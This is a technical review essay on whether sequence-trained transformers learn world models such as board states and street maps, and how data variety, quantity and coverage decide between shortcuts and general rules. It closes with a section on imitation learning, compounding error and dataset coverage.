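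After the first layer, the activations for two links were similar if the links were close together in the graph. The activations closely matched a code from spectral graph theory. This code treats each link as a point and joins two points if their links share a node. Each point's coordinates come from eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the points are joined. The eigenvectors with the smallest nonzero eigenvalues give similar coordinates to points that are close together. For four places in a row, A, B, C and D, the first such coordinate is 0.71 for link AB, 0 for BC and −0.71 for CD. In a four-head network, the distances between links in the activations had a correlation of 0.92 with the distances in this code.

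With such a code, finding a path takes only a series of comparisons. At each node, a traveller takes the link whose code is closest to that of any link at the goal. For example, a traveller going from A to D who has reached B can take AB, whose code is 1.41 away from that of CD, or BC, whose code is 0.71 away. BC is closer, so the traveller goes on to C. Cohen and colleagues programmed this rule and solved 99.32 per cent of the test cases.

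The similar scores do not prove that the network follows the same rule. One coordinate was enough for about 80 per cent of the graphs, and the researchers used more where necessary, which gave their program some advantage. They found attention heads that pick out the links at the current node and at the goal, as the rule requires. However, they did not edit the code to see whether the path changed.

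### Does the world have to change?

These cases suggest that goal-directed training is more likely to build a map when the world changes between examples. In a fixed world, a network can memorise which turns lead to which goals. If the layout changes with every example, memorised turns are useless, so the network has to read and represent each new layout. This would explain why training on shortest paths produced a poor map of Manhattan but a good representation of unfamiliar graphs.

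Baumgartner and colleagues' shortest-path networks don't fit this neatly, because the names in their grids changed every time and they still seemed to lack a clean map. The fixed 4×4 layout may not explain this, since Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, found a map under very similar conditions. Their transformer received a record of mostly random exploration in a 5×5 grid, with new codes for the squares in each example, and learned to predict the best move towards a reward. From its second layer, Fang and Rajan could read both the coordinates of the current square and the direction of the reward. When the record contained only a roundabout route to the reward, the network took a shortcut in over 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for a chance policy. The shortcuts often crossed squares that were not in the record.

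Varying the layout itself did not produce a better map. Fang and Rajan also trained a network on branching mazes of different shapes, and it represented only their coarse structure. In the test maze, only 6 of 127 places required a choice between branches, and almost everywhere else the best move was back towards the root. The network made that move by default and marked the few places on the path from the root to the reward.

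*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against the distinction. It used graphs in which many separate arms of equal length extend from one centre. Given the end of an arm, a network had to produce the path to it from the centre. The hard part is choosing the right arm at the first step. Networks memorised the individual links of a fixed graph and were trained on the full paths of some arms. They then chose the correct first step on arms whose full paths were not in the training data, with up to 100 per cent accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. The codes for the two ends of an arm were similar, even in networks trained only on single links.

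When earlier researchers put a new graph of this kind into every prompt, networks failed even on tiny graphs. After the first step, each node on an arm has only one possible successor, so a network can predict the rest of the path by looking up the next link. Once it has learned this shortcut, predicting the later steps no longer helps it learn the first one, and it guesses an arm at random. Networks therefore learned a global map in the fixed world and a shortcut in the changing one, the opposite of what the distinction predicts. However, the networks with the fixed graph had an easier task than the Manhattan networks, because every token named a node and they never had to work out their position from a list of turns.

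Training on a fixed world does not always produce a map, even when the data are random walks. In *When Does Geometry Emerge from Memorization in Transformers?*, Reddy, Manohar and Turlapaty (2026) trained networks to memorise which nodes follow which in 60-node graphs. For chains and rings, the networks learned every link, but distances between their activations had almost no correlation with distances in the graph (0.04). For an irregular graph with some long-range links, the correlation was 0.63. Training on eight-node random walks gave a similar pattern, with correlations of about 0.02 or less for chains and rings and 0.52 for the irregular graph. Every link in these chains and rings ran one way, so each step of a random walk was predetermined, but Reddy and colleagues report that the overall pattern also held with two-way links.

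The results better fit the idea that training on paths builds a map when no simpler rule predicts them. Changing the layout rules out memorised routes, but a network can still follow a corridor one square at a time or head back towards the root by default. To test the idea, researchers could retrain Baumgartner and colleagues' networks on grids with some streets closed at random, where the layout varies and the shortest path often leads away from the goal. If the shortest-path network then solved unfamiliar grids but probes and causal edits still revealed no map, that would be evidence against both this idea and the distinction between fixed and changing worlds.

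## Is it variety or quantity of data?

Random data gave much better results than skilled data in Othello and Manhattan, but the networks also trained on far more of it. Li and colleagues acknowledged this for Othello, describing the contrast between their two datasets as "data quality vs. quantity". The table compares the amounts in the main experiments.

| Datasets compared | Sequences, random to skilled | Tokens, random to skilled | Network sizes |
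|---|---|---|---|
| Othello: random v tournament | 180 to 1 | 180 to 1 | Same |
| Manhattan: random walks v shortest routes | 31 to 1 | 39 to 1 | 1.5 billion v 89 million parameters |
| Manhattan: random walks v noisy shortest routes | 3 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 | Same |
| Chess: random v Millionbase | 1 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | Same |
| Chess: random v Stockfish | 1.3 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | Same |
| Chess: random v Lichess | 0.6 to 1 | 0.85 to 1 | Same |

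If quantity were the whole explanation, the advantage of random data should shrink as these ratios approach one. It roughly does from Othello to chess. But in Manhattan, training on random walks produced a far better map than training on noisy shortest routes, even though the random-walk dataset was only about three times as large.

### Othello with equal numbers of games

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven families of language model on different amounts of Li and colleagues' Othello data. For each amount, they trained two models per family, one from scratch and one starting from a version already trained on ordinary text, which gave 14 models. Games from both sources nearly always last 60 moves, so equal numbers of games contain about the same number of tokens. The table shows how often the top prediction was an illegal move for the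 models trained from scratch.

| Training games | GPT-2, tournament | GPT-2, random | All seven, tournament | All seven, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.8% | 49.2% | 21–50% | 36–74% |
| 20,000 | 17.7% | 26.8% | 5–18% | 24–38% |
| About 113,000 (all tournament games) | 5.6% | – | 4–6% | – |
| 200,000 | – | 13.6% | – | 14–21% |
| 2 million | – | 10.4% | – | 8–16% |
| About 23.8 million (all random games) | – | under 0.1% | – | under 0.1% |

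With 20,000 training games, all 14 models made fewer illegal predictions when the games came from tournaments than when they were random. Every model still had a higher error rate after training on 2 million random games, about 18 times the size of the whole tournament set, than after training on the tournament games. Random games gave better results only with the full set.

These figures do not show which models represent the board better, because Yuan and Søgaard tested each model on the kind of game it was trained on. Random games are harder to predict, so the random-game models may track the board as well as the tournament models and still make more errors.

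Yuan and Søgaard also fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measured how similar the two then were. For models trained from scratch on 20,000 games, the similarity averaged 82 per cent for both kinds of game when they fitted the map with matched examples. They see such high scores as evidence that different models learn the same features of the board. But two models that predict similar moves may well have similar final activations even if neither represents the board accurately, so we can't tell from these scores which kind of game led to a better representation of the board.

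Another test required the models to produce two moves in a row. With 20,000 games, GPT-2 failed 35 per cent of the time on tournament games and 71 per cent on random ones. With all the games, it failed 28 per cent of the time on tournament games and 5 per cent on random ones. The 5 per cent is puzzling, because a model whose single moves are illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time should fail on only about 0.2 per cent of pairs if it continues from its own legal moves. Some of these failures probably come from the way the test asks for two moves, rather than from poor board tracking.

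The effect of adding random games is also uneven. Going from 20,000 to 2 million games cuts GPT-2's error rate by a factor of only 2.6, while the next twelvefold increase cuts it by a factor of more than 100. One model pretrained on text got worse with more data: 25 per cent of its predictions were illegal after 20,000 random games and 45 per cent after 200,000. Yuan and Søgaard used default training settings, which may suit some amounts of data better than others. I would therefore not use these results to estimate how many random games are worth one tournament game.

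### The number of chess moves

Results were similar for the equal-sized chess datasets. Balogh and Jelasity trained one network on 500,000 random games and another on 500,000 curated games. Both predicted legal moves about 96 per cent of the time, and probes read the board somewhat better from the network trained on curated games. Again, each network was tested on the kind of game it was trained on.

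On this kind of test, the number of moves in the training set seems to matter much more than who played them. Across all six of their datasets, dividing 1.55 million by the number of training moves gives the share of illegal predictions to within about 15 per cent:

| Training games | Training moves | Illegal predictions per 10,000 | Estimate from number of moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millionbase, 500,000 | 37 million | 360 | 414 |
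| Random, 500,000 | 48 million | 366 | 320 |
| Random, 2 million | 194 million | 86 | 80 |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 642 million | 23 | 24 |
| Random, 10 million | 969 million | 14 | 16 |
| Lichess, 16 million | 1,138 million | 15 | 14 |

This is only a rule of thumb, with a constant chosen to fit six points, and the three curated sets come from different kinds of player. Still, there is no sign that curated games stop being useful as their number grows.

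Who played the training games matters more when both networks face the same kind of opponent. Against a White player who moved at random, the network trained on 500,000 random games made about one illegal move per 130 moves, and the one trained on 500,000 Millionbase games made one per 90. When the training target gave equal probability to all legal options, the random-game network made one per 106 and the Millionbase network one per 50. So with equal numbers of games, random data gave better results in random play, though the random set also contained more moves.

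### Cheap data or new situations?

Random data may work well simply because it is easier to produce in bulk. If so, an equal amount of data from skilled players should work just as well. But if random data works well because it keeps supplying new situations while skilled players repeat themselves, adding more data from skilled players should help less and less.

The chess results mostly fit the quantity explanation, at least when each network is tested on familiar games, but the Manhattan results fit the variety explanation much better. Vafa and colleagues' noisy shortest routes contain 14 times as many tokens as the ordinary ones, and the network trained on them was 17 times as large, yet its distinction and compression scores were hardly different. The random walks contain only 2.8 times as many tokens as the noisy routes, but a network of the same size trained on them scored far better,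 even though the noisy-route network processed more tokens in total over its repeated passes.

A network may need some minimum number of different routes before it forms a map, and only the random walks may have exceeded that number. Training the same network on a third of the random walks would test this.

Network size is a less likely explanation. The shortest-route network has 12 layers with a width of 768, and the smaller random-walk network that Beckmann and colleagues studied has 48 layers with a width of 384. A transformer's layers contain roughly 12 × (number of layers) × (width)² parameters, so both networks have about 85 million parameters in their layers. Yet Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read nearly every intersection from the random-walk network and only about one in eight from the shortest-route network. The total number of parameters cannot explain this gap, though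 the difference in depth may matter.

In Manhattan, the effects of variety and quantity are also hard to separate completely. There are only about 21 million shortest routes, one for each pair of origin and destination, so it is impossible to collect 91 million different ones to match the random walks. Random walks are far more numerous. With two legal turns at each intersection, there are about a million possible 20-turn walks from a single starting point. A fair comparison would therefore have to use fewer random walks.

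### Removing one kind of position

Marosi and Antal more cleanly separated the amount of data from the situations it covers. They trained chess networks on complete games but ignored 90 per cent of the predictions made when a player was in check, which happens on about 7 per cent of boards. They then measured how the networks divided probability between legal escapes and moves that left the king in danger. To give legal escapes a 70 per cent share, these networks had to be 0.40 nats better at predicting moves in other positions than networks trained on every prediction were when they reached that share. Ignoring the same proportion of all predictions, chosen at random, caused no delay. The delay therefore came from the missing training on check positions rather than the small reduction in total training.

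They also tried keeping all the check positions but giving each a tenth of its normal weight in training. This gave the same result as keeping a tenth of them at full weight, so having ten times as many different examples did not help when their combined weight was the same. This suggests that, for a rule like this one, the share of training devoted to a kind of situation can matter more than the number of different examples of it.

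More training on other positions partly makes up for missing ones. Marosi and Antal describe this with a simple formula. If training keeps a share f of the check positions, the odds that the network gives to a legal escape are

(f + τ) / (1 + τ)

times those of a network trained on all of them, when both predict other positions equally well. Here τ measures how much the other positions teach about escaping check. It fell from about 0.15 early in training to 0.014 later. With a tenth of the check positions, a network's odds were therefore about 22 per cent of the fully trained network's at first, but only 11 per cent later. More data of other kinds did not close the gap.

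Restoring the missing data closed the gap quickly, as in the related experiment. To reach the target, the best-trained networks needed at most 7.5 per cent of the tokens a new network would need, even counting some preparatory training steps. If this holds for other rules, adding a small number of random games to a large set of skilled ones might give most of the benefit of random data.

Variety can also do harm when data are scarce. *WoMAP* (2025) tested a model that predicts what a robot will see as it searches for objects in simulated kitchens, varying the number of scenes while keeping the number of recorded journeys fixed. With 100 or 200 journeys, more scenes made the robot less successful, but with 500 they made it more successful. The paper suggests that a small dataset is better used to learn a few scenes well. Something similar may explain why random Othello games did worse in small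 amounts and better in very large ones, although checking this would also require changing the test games.

### An experiment to settle the question

A better experiment would vary skill, variety and quantity separately. Othello would suit it well because nearly all games have the same length and none end in resignation. One engine could generate all the data, replacing its chosen move with a random legal one 0, 5, 25 or 100 per cent of the time. Neumann and Gros found a range of temperatures in which AlphaZero played about equally well but visited different numbers of positions. The experimenters could use that range to vary repetition without changing skill much.

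To separate the effects of variety and quantity, researchers would train identical networks on, say, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million games from each kind of player, with the same number of training steps each time. They would count the distinct positions and how often each kind of position occurs, and repeat every training run several times. Training on a few mixtures of skilled and random games would show whether a little random data is enough. Finally, they would test every network on every kind of game, including one kind that none were trained on.

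If random-data and skilled-data networks trained on equal amounts of data did equally well on every test, the only advantage of random data would be that it is easier to generate. If the skilled-data networks stopped improving while the random-data networks kept improving, and more varied skilled play removed the difference, that would be strong evidence for the coverage hypothesis. Each network might instead do best on the kind of game it was trained on, in which case neither kind of data would be better in general.

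No published study seems to have done all of this. Yuan and Søgaard matched the amounts of data but not the test games, and Balogh and Jelasity had only one pair of datasets with equal numbers of games. Walker and Lyons tested networks on both human and random chess games but trained them only on human ones. A next step that would take little compute is to train the same networks on 10 million random games, cut to the length of human games.

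## How does narrow data lead to shortcuts?

The Othello, chess and Manhattan datasets differ in too many ways to show what variety does by itself. In small artificial tasks, researchers can change one property of the data at a time and see which of several possible solutions a network learns.

### What the data leave open

More than one solution usually fits a training set. On the four-corner map, a network could predict every shortest route by storing the streets and their lengths, or by memorising one turn for each combination of corner and destination. Both methods predict the training data perfectly, so storing the real map gives no lower loss than memorising the turns.

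Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, prove how much the data leave open in a simplified version of this problem. Each training sequence names a start and a target in a graph, then lists the nodes on a path between them. If the network's prediction depends only on the target t and the current node c, training reaches its lowest loss when the probability of moving to node k is

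n(t, c, k) / Σ n(t, c, k′),

where n(t, c, k) is the number of times a training path to t went from c to k, and the sum runs over all possible next nodes. If no training path to t passes through c, any prediction there has the same loss. *ALPINE* (2024) makes a related point about joining routes. Suppose the data contain a path from A to B and another from B to C, but no path to C that passes through A. Nothing in the training then teaches the simple transformer it analyses that C is reachable from A.

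Such gaps allow a shortcut but don't force one. Noroozizadeh and colleagues' networks, for example, chose the right first step on arms whose full paths they had never seen. What a network does in a gap depends on which solution is easiest for it to learn. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, summarise earlier research on this using two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data, and its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A shortcut is a highly available feature that narrow data make highly predictive. More varied data can include cases where the shortcut fails, or make the shortcut harder to learn.

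### Copying by position or by content

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, study a case where the shortcut always works in training, so variety can only make the shortcut harder to learn. A trigger token appears twice in each sequence, and the network must output the token that followed its first appearance. In training, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger always equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. If this number is 3, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at 5 and the second trigger at 9.

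A network can solve this by finding the earlier trigger and copying the next token, a mechanism called an induction head. It can also ignore the trigger and copy the token in the middle of the sequence. Both methods are always right in training, but only the induction head works when the two gaps differ.

Which one the network learns depends on the variety of gaps. If q(ℓ) is the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, Kawata and colleagues measure variety by

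R = max [q(ℓ)/ℓ] / Σ [q(ℓ)/ℓ].

They prove that the network learns to copy correctly for all gaps if R is below one threshold, and fails on some sequences with unequal gaps if R is above another. Both thresholds are roughly proportional to one divided by the number of different triggers. Longer gaps also lower R, even if the range is no wider:

| Gaps in training | R |
|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1.00 |
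| 3 to 8, equally often | 0.27 |
| 10 to 15, equally often | 0.20 |

The proof follows a one-layer transformer through one large training step on the weights that produce its output and one on the weights that direct its attention. Sequences with a gap of 3 strengthen a link from position 9 to position 5, those with a gap of 4 strengthen a link from 11 to 6, and so on. Each positional link grows only with its gap's share of the data. But every sequence also strengthens the copying link, which runs from a trigger to the token after its earlier appearance, so these contributions add up across gaps. R is roughly the strength of the strongest positional link divided by that of the copying link. More triggers split the copying signal, so the gaps must be more varied to compensate.

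The theorem holds even with unlimited training sequences, so in this task more data of the same narrow kind cannot replace variety. But it covers only the first steps of training. When Kawata and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer in the ordinary way, a wider range of gaps again improved accuracy on unequal gaps, but the change was more gradual.

Kawata and colleagues calculate that getting below the threshold takes the least computation per sequence when each gap's share of the data is proportional to its length, with gaps running from 1 up to the number of triggers. With four triggers, gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 would make up 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the data. If the gaps start at 1 and are equally common instead, their range has to grow exponentially with the number of triggers.

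### Learning a rule or learning its tokens

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) varied four properties of the data in a task about abstract patterns. The network receives an example such as "cat dog cat" (pattern ABA) or "cat dog dog" (pattern ABB). It then receives two new tokens and must complete the same pattern.

To check whether the network represents the pattern itself, the researchers made a causal edit at the third token, subtracting the average activations for one pattern and adding those for the other. The flip rate is how often the network then gives the answer the other pattern requires. They measured it when the network first reached 95 per cent accuracy.

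| What they varied | Narrow data | Flip rate | Broader data | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Share of tokens that always play the same role, A or B | 100% | near 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0% | 500 or more | close to 100% |
| Number of patterns (vocabulary of 100) | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |

Of these comparisons, the vocabulary one isolates variety best, because every network in it trained on 2 million different prompts. The networks trained on only 200 examples memorised them and failed on new ones, which is ordinary overfitting. In the comparison between two and ten patterns, the ten were five tokens long and the original two were three, so length may have contributed to the result.

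Fixing each token's role creates a shortcut. If "cat" only ever plays role A, a network that sees it in third place can infer ABA without comparing it with the first token. Networks trained this way were almost perfect on ordinary tests. When Li and Webb swapped the roles at test time, networks with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but those with a much larger vocabulary still succeeded, even when every training token had a fixed role. The shortcut fit the training data in both cases, but with thousands of tokens it requires memorising thousands of roles, and the general rule was probably easier to learn.

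The thresholds in the table also depend on when in training they are measured. With vocabularies of 50 and 100, the networks eventually switched to representing the pattern if training continued long after they had become accurate. For a vocabulary of 50, this took about 6.5 times as long as reaching 95 per cent accuracy. Narrow data had therefore delayed the general solution in these networks, which had 86 million parameters, but had not prevented it. A network with only 0.5 million parameters took longer to become accurate, but had a flip rate of 96 per cent as soon as it did. Li and Webb suggest that it lacked the capacity for the shortcut.

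### Fit against complexity

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) models the choice between solutions as a trade-off between how well each one fits the data and how complex it is. In one of the paper's tasks, each training sequence is a series of balls drawn from one of D urns. Each urn has its own mix of eight colours, and the network predicts the next ball.

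A memorising predictor stores the mix in every training urn and works out which urn the draws probably came from. A generalising predictor adds one to the count of each colour and uses the resulting proportions. If there are eight colours and 5 of the first 12 balls are red, it gives red a probability of (5 + 1)/(12 + 8), or 30 per cent. If the draws fit only one of the training urns, and 45 per cent of its balls are red, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of about 45 per cent. It predicts more accurately than the generalising predictor on the training urns but poorly on new ones.

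After N training steps, the model gives the log-odds that the network memorises as

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training urns, and ΔK is how much more complex it is. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing each predictor's program and stored data, then raise the estimate to a power β. They fit α, β and γ. The network's prediction is a weighted average of the two predictors' outputs, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on the memorising predictor's.

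Some invented numbers show how this works. Let α be 0.5, γΔL be 0.02 and ΔK be 6:

| Training steps | Fit term | η | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | −4 | 2% |
| 90,000 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 250,000 | 10 | 4 | 98% |

Now suppose that adding urns doubles ΔK, because there is more to store, and halves ΔL, because the training urns cover the possible mixes better. The two predictors then tie only after 1.44 million steps, 16 times as many as before. Variety therefore makes a network generalise for longer, and the effect is more than proportional. To observe the switch to memorising, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on up to 128 urns for 100,000 steps, but needed 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512.

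The formula's predictions closely matched the networks' in the urn task, with an average rank correlation of 0.97. Wider networks memorised more, as if they had a weaker penalty for complexity. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports similar changes in networks trained on sequences from 8 to 1,024 random processes, but those networks moved between four predictors, two that memorise and two that generalise.

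Li and Webb's larger networks changed in the opposite direction, from a shortcut to a general rule. The two results are compatible because memorising the training urns gave the urn networks a lasting advantage in predictions on those urns. In Li and Webb's task, a shortcut can have no such advantage, because the general rule already predicts perfectly. The same is true of legal moves in random Othello games.

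### When a few exceptions are enough

In Chou and Hoang's own experiments, data that strongly favoured a shortcut sometimes led to better generalisation. Their networks had to classify the sum of five numbers as odd or even, and the shortcut was to use only the largest number. The table shows how many of 30 networks learned the real rule, meaning that at some point in training they correctly classified all 2,048 test examples where the shortcut fails.

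| Training examples the shortcut gets right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

Chou and Hoang suggest that the two-layer networks first learned the shortcut, which left almost no loss on the examples it gets right, so training then responded mainly to the exceptions. By the end of training on the 90 per cent data, the exceptions influenced the weights of the two-layer networks about 17 times as strongly as the other examples did. In the one-layer networks, they had about 9 times as much influence as the other examples, but those networks still relied on the shortcut.

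At 50 per cent, the largest number gives no information about the answer, so the two-layer networks failed there because they didn't find a difficult rule, not because they took a shortcut. A partly reliable shortcut may have given the other networks a useful start. Still, the result suggests that networks don't always learn the most from the data with the fewest regularities.

It also suggests that a network may need only a modest share of exceptions, which human chess games contain and shortest routes do not.

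### Exact shortcuts

A network can also take a shortcut in its computation without losing the world state. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) define a shortcut as any way of finding an automaton's state with far fewer layers than the sequence has steps. For example, each 1 in a sequence might flip a light between on and off, while each 0 leaves it unchanged. A recurrent network can update the light's state at every step. A transformer can find the exact state in a single layer by counting all the 1s at once and checking whether the total is odd.

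Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can do something similar for every finite automaton. It computes the joint effect of each pair of neighbouring moves, then combines pairs into fours, fours into eights, and so on, so 64 moves take only six rounds. Some worlds need even less computation. For example, two layers are enough to track a walker in a corridor with a wall at each end, however long the corridor or the walk. Attention heads in their trained networks detected when the walker was at a wall, as this solution requires.

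In the experiments, transformers learned to track the states of 19 automata over sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 training runs was over 99 per cent accurate. But the networks did worse on longer sequences, and the one tracking the light, which each 1 switches on or off, also did worse when the sequence contained unusually many or few 1s. In training, each symbol was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so fewer than one sequence in a billion would have 80 or more 1s, and the network had probably never learned whether 80 is odd or even.

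This complicates the coverage hypothesis. The light has only two states, and random sequences visit both about equally often, so the data covers the states almost as well as possible. The data does not fully cover the count, which the network uses to find the state but which is not part of the world. Training data may therefore need to cover a network's intermediate quantities as well as the world's states. A recurrent network made no such errors, and neither did a transformer that wrote out the intermediate states and attended mainly to recent tokens.

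A network can therefore track the state well on familiar sequences but fail on unfamiliar ones, much as the random-walk network in Manhattan lost its place despite its good map. Liu and colleagues' general construction cannot explain how that network tracked its position. The construction needs a layer whose width is on the order of the number of states squared, about 21 million for Manhattan's 4,580 intersections, so the network must have exploited regularities in the streets.

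### From small tasks to boards and maps

No one seems to have proved a threshold like Kawata and colleagues' for Othello, chess or a street map. Their proof compares two known mechanisms whose strength they can calculate. For a board game, nobody has a full list of the possible shortcuts or a measure of how quickly a network learns each one.

The idea behind the proof may still apply to maps. Training strengthens a memorised stretch of route only through rides that include that stretch, but it can strengthen knowledge of a street through every ride along it. More varied routes should therefore favour learning the streets over memorising stretches of route. This would fit the Manhattan results, but nobody has measured these two effects in a network trained on routes.

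Wang and colleagues' theorem comes closest to covering maps, but it gives no threshold and assumes that the network is given the current node, which the Manhattan networks had to infer from a list of turns. Since shortest routes show only one turn for each intersection and destination, the theorem implies that the best predictor gives that turn all its probability. Training would then do little to make a network represent the other legal turns, which is consistent with it learning the direction to a destination without learning the street map.

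The trade-off between fit and complexity is harder to apply to the Manhattan network. A program that stored the streets and searched for the shortest path would be far shorter than a table listing a turn for every combination of intersection and destination. If program length were the only constraint, the network should have learned a map from shortest routes. It mostly did not, perhaps because such a search takes many steps and the network had only 12 layers. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures little about how easily a transformer can carry out a given program.

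Experiments on planning puzzles provide more direct evidence. Emami and colleagues trained copies of the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, on optimal plans, random walks with repeated states, or random walks without them. Models trained on the random walks, which were more varied, generally recovered the puzzle's rules and state better, on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. Some models assigned probabilities that did not separate valid actions from invalid ones, but a linear probe on their activations could distinguish the two. The experiment compares only three ways of producing plans, so it cannot locate a threshold for how much variety is needed.

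Any threshold probably also depends on the size of the world. In *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026), transformers learned to predict the results of moves in small mazes. The 4×4 and 4×5 mazes required several times as much training data as the 3×3 ones, although the rules were the same. More examples, and more varied ones, improved the predictions but did not always make them perfect.

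## How much coverage does learning from demonstrations need?

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs face a similar problem and have worked out in some detail how much coverage a learner needs. In imitation learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. Offline reinforcement learning also uses a fixed set of recordings, but these include the reward that followed each action, so the program can learn to do better than whoever produced the data. Learning to act well requires much less coverage than learning to predict the result of every possible action.

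### Compounding error

A cloned policy can do badly even if it nearly always agrees with the expert in the states the expert visits. One mistake may lead to a state the expert never reached, where the policy has learned nothing useful and will probably make more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in earlier work. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits. Its expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

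εT².

If ε is 0.01 and T is 100, the policy makes an average of one mistake per episode along the expert's path. The bound is 100, the highest possible cost. The expected cost is below the bound even if the policy never recovers and every step from the first mistake onwards has a cost of 1. The chance of having made a mistake by step t is then 1 − 0.99^t, and summing this over 100 steps gives an expected cost of 37. The same sum for a 10-step task is 0.53, so a task ten times as long has about 70 times the expected cost. If the policy instead returned to the expert's path immediately after each mistake, the expected cost over 100 steps would be εT, or 1.

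The same thing can happen in sequence prediction. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a program learns to predict each symbol from the correct previous one, but at test time must use its own previous output. With the same ε and T, their formula gives about 29 wrong symbols out of 100.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects data in the states that the learner itself reaches:

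1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it visits.
3. Have the expert say what they would do in each of those states.
4. Add these answers to the data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

If a policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states it visits itself, its extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If a wrong turn adds at most three steps, the bound in the example above is 3. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than for cloning. Achieving the same ε may also be harder, because the policy has to match the expert in a wider range of states.

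Random play produces both unusual states and unskilled actions. DAgger's data also include unusual states, the ones that follow mistakes, but the actions it learns from are still the expert's.

### When length stops mattering

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that cloning can do much better than the εT² bound suggests. They analyse cloning with the same logarithmic loss that next-token prediction uses, for an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

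8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the highest possible total reward for an episode and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. The length of the task does not appear. With a million possible policies, 1,000 demonstrations and R = 1, the shortfall is at most 0.14 with 95 per cent confidence, whether an episode has 10 steps or 10,000.

The proof considers whole episodes instead of single steps. The learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. A disagreement can lower the episode's total reward by at most R. In the earlier example, the chance of a disagreement is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63 per cent, so a 1 per cent error rate per step is still bad. But a longer demonstration also contains more information about the expert. Foster and colleagues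 prove that n demonstrations are enough to keep the chance of any disagreement low, however long the episodes are, which in long episodes means a very low error rate per step.

If rewards accumulate at every step, R grows with T, so the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T². The result also requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. An expert who acts partly at random is harder to imitate. The shortfall then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and if rewards accumulate, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with T².

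In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes did not make the learner noticeably worse. Longer episodes did make it worse in a third task, where a network had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert, which seemed to need a more complex network for longer strings. Of the three tasks, this one is most like the board games, because the network must keep track of which brackets are still open.

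Later research shows how much depends on these conditions. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that cloning got worse with task length when the learner saw only part of the state. Its results suggest that this often happens because the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, rather than because it has too few demonstrations. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that, in the worst case, efficient changes to next-token prediction are unlikely to help such learners much. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with length when actions are continuous, as in controlling a robot arm, whereas with discrete tokens they grow at most polynomially. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) found that errors commonly grew in policies that plan several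 actions at a time. It concludes that ordinary imitation learning does not reliably teach recovery from errors.

Noise in the demonstrations can be even more damaging. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who follows a good policy but at each step acts on random noise instead with probability η. To match the good policy, cloning may need a number of demonstrations proportional to

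(1 − η)^−(T+2).

With 5 per cent noise, this factor is 187 for 100 steps and about 32,000 for 200 steps. Only 0.6 per cent of 100-step demonstrations would contain no noise. If the learner can instead ask the same noisy expert what to do in the states the learner reaches, as in DAgger, the number of episodes it needs grows only with T².

### Measuring coverage

Offline reinforcement learning has a standard measure of how well a dataset covers a policy. Let d(s, a) be the share of its steps in which a policy π is in state s and takes action a, usually with less weight on later steps. Let μ(s, a) be the share of the data with the same state and action. The policy's concentrability is the largest ratio between the two:

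C(π) = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a).

If a policy spends 20 per cent of its steps turning left at a certain junction, and that turn makes up 2 per cent of the data, the ratio for that turn is 10. If the data never include a turn that the policy makes, the concentrability is infinite.

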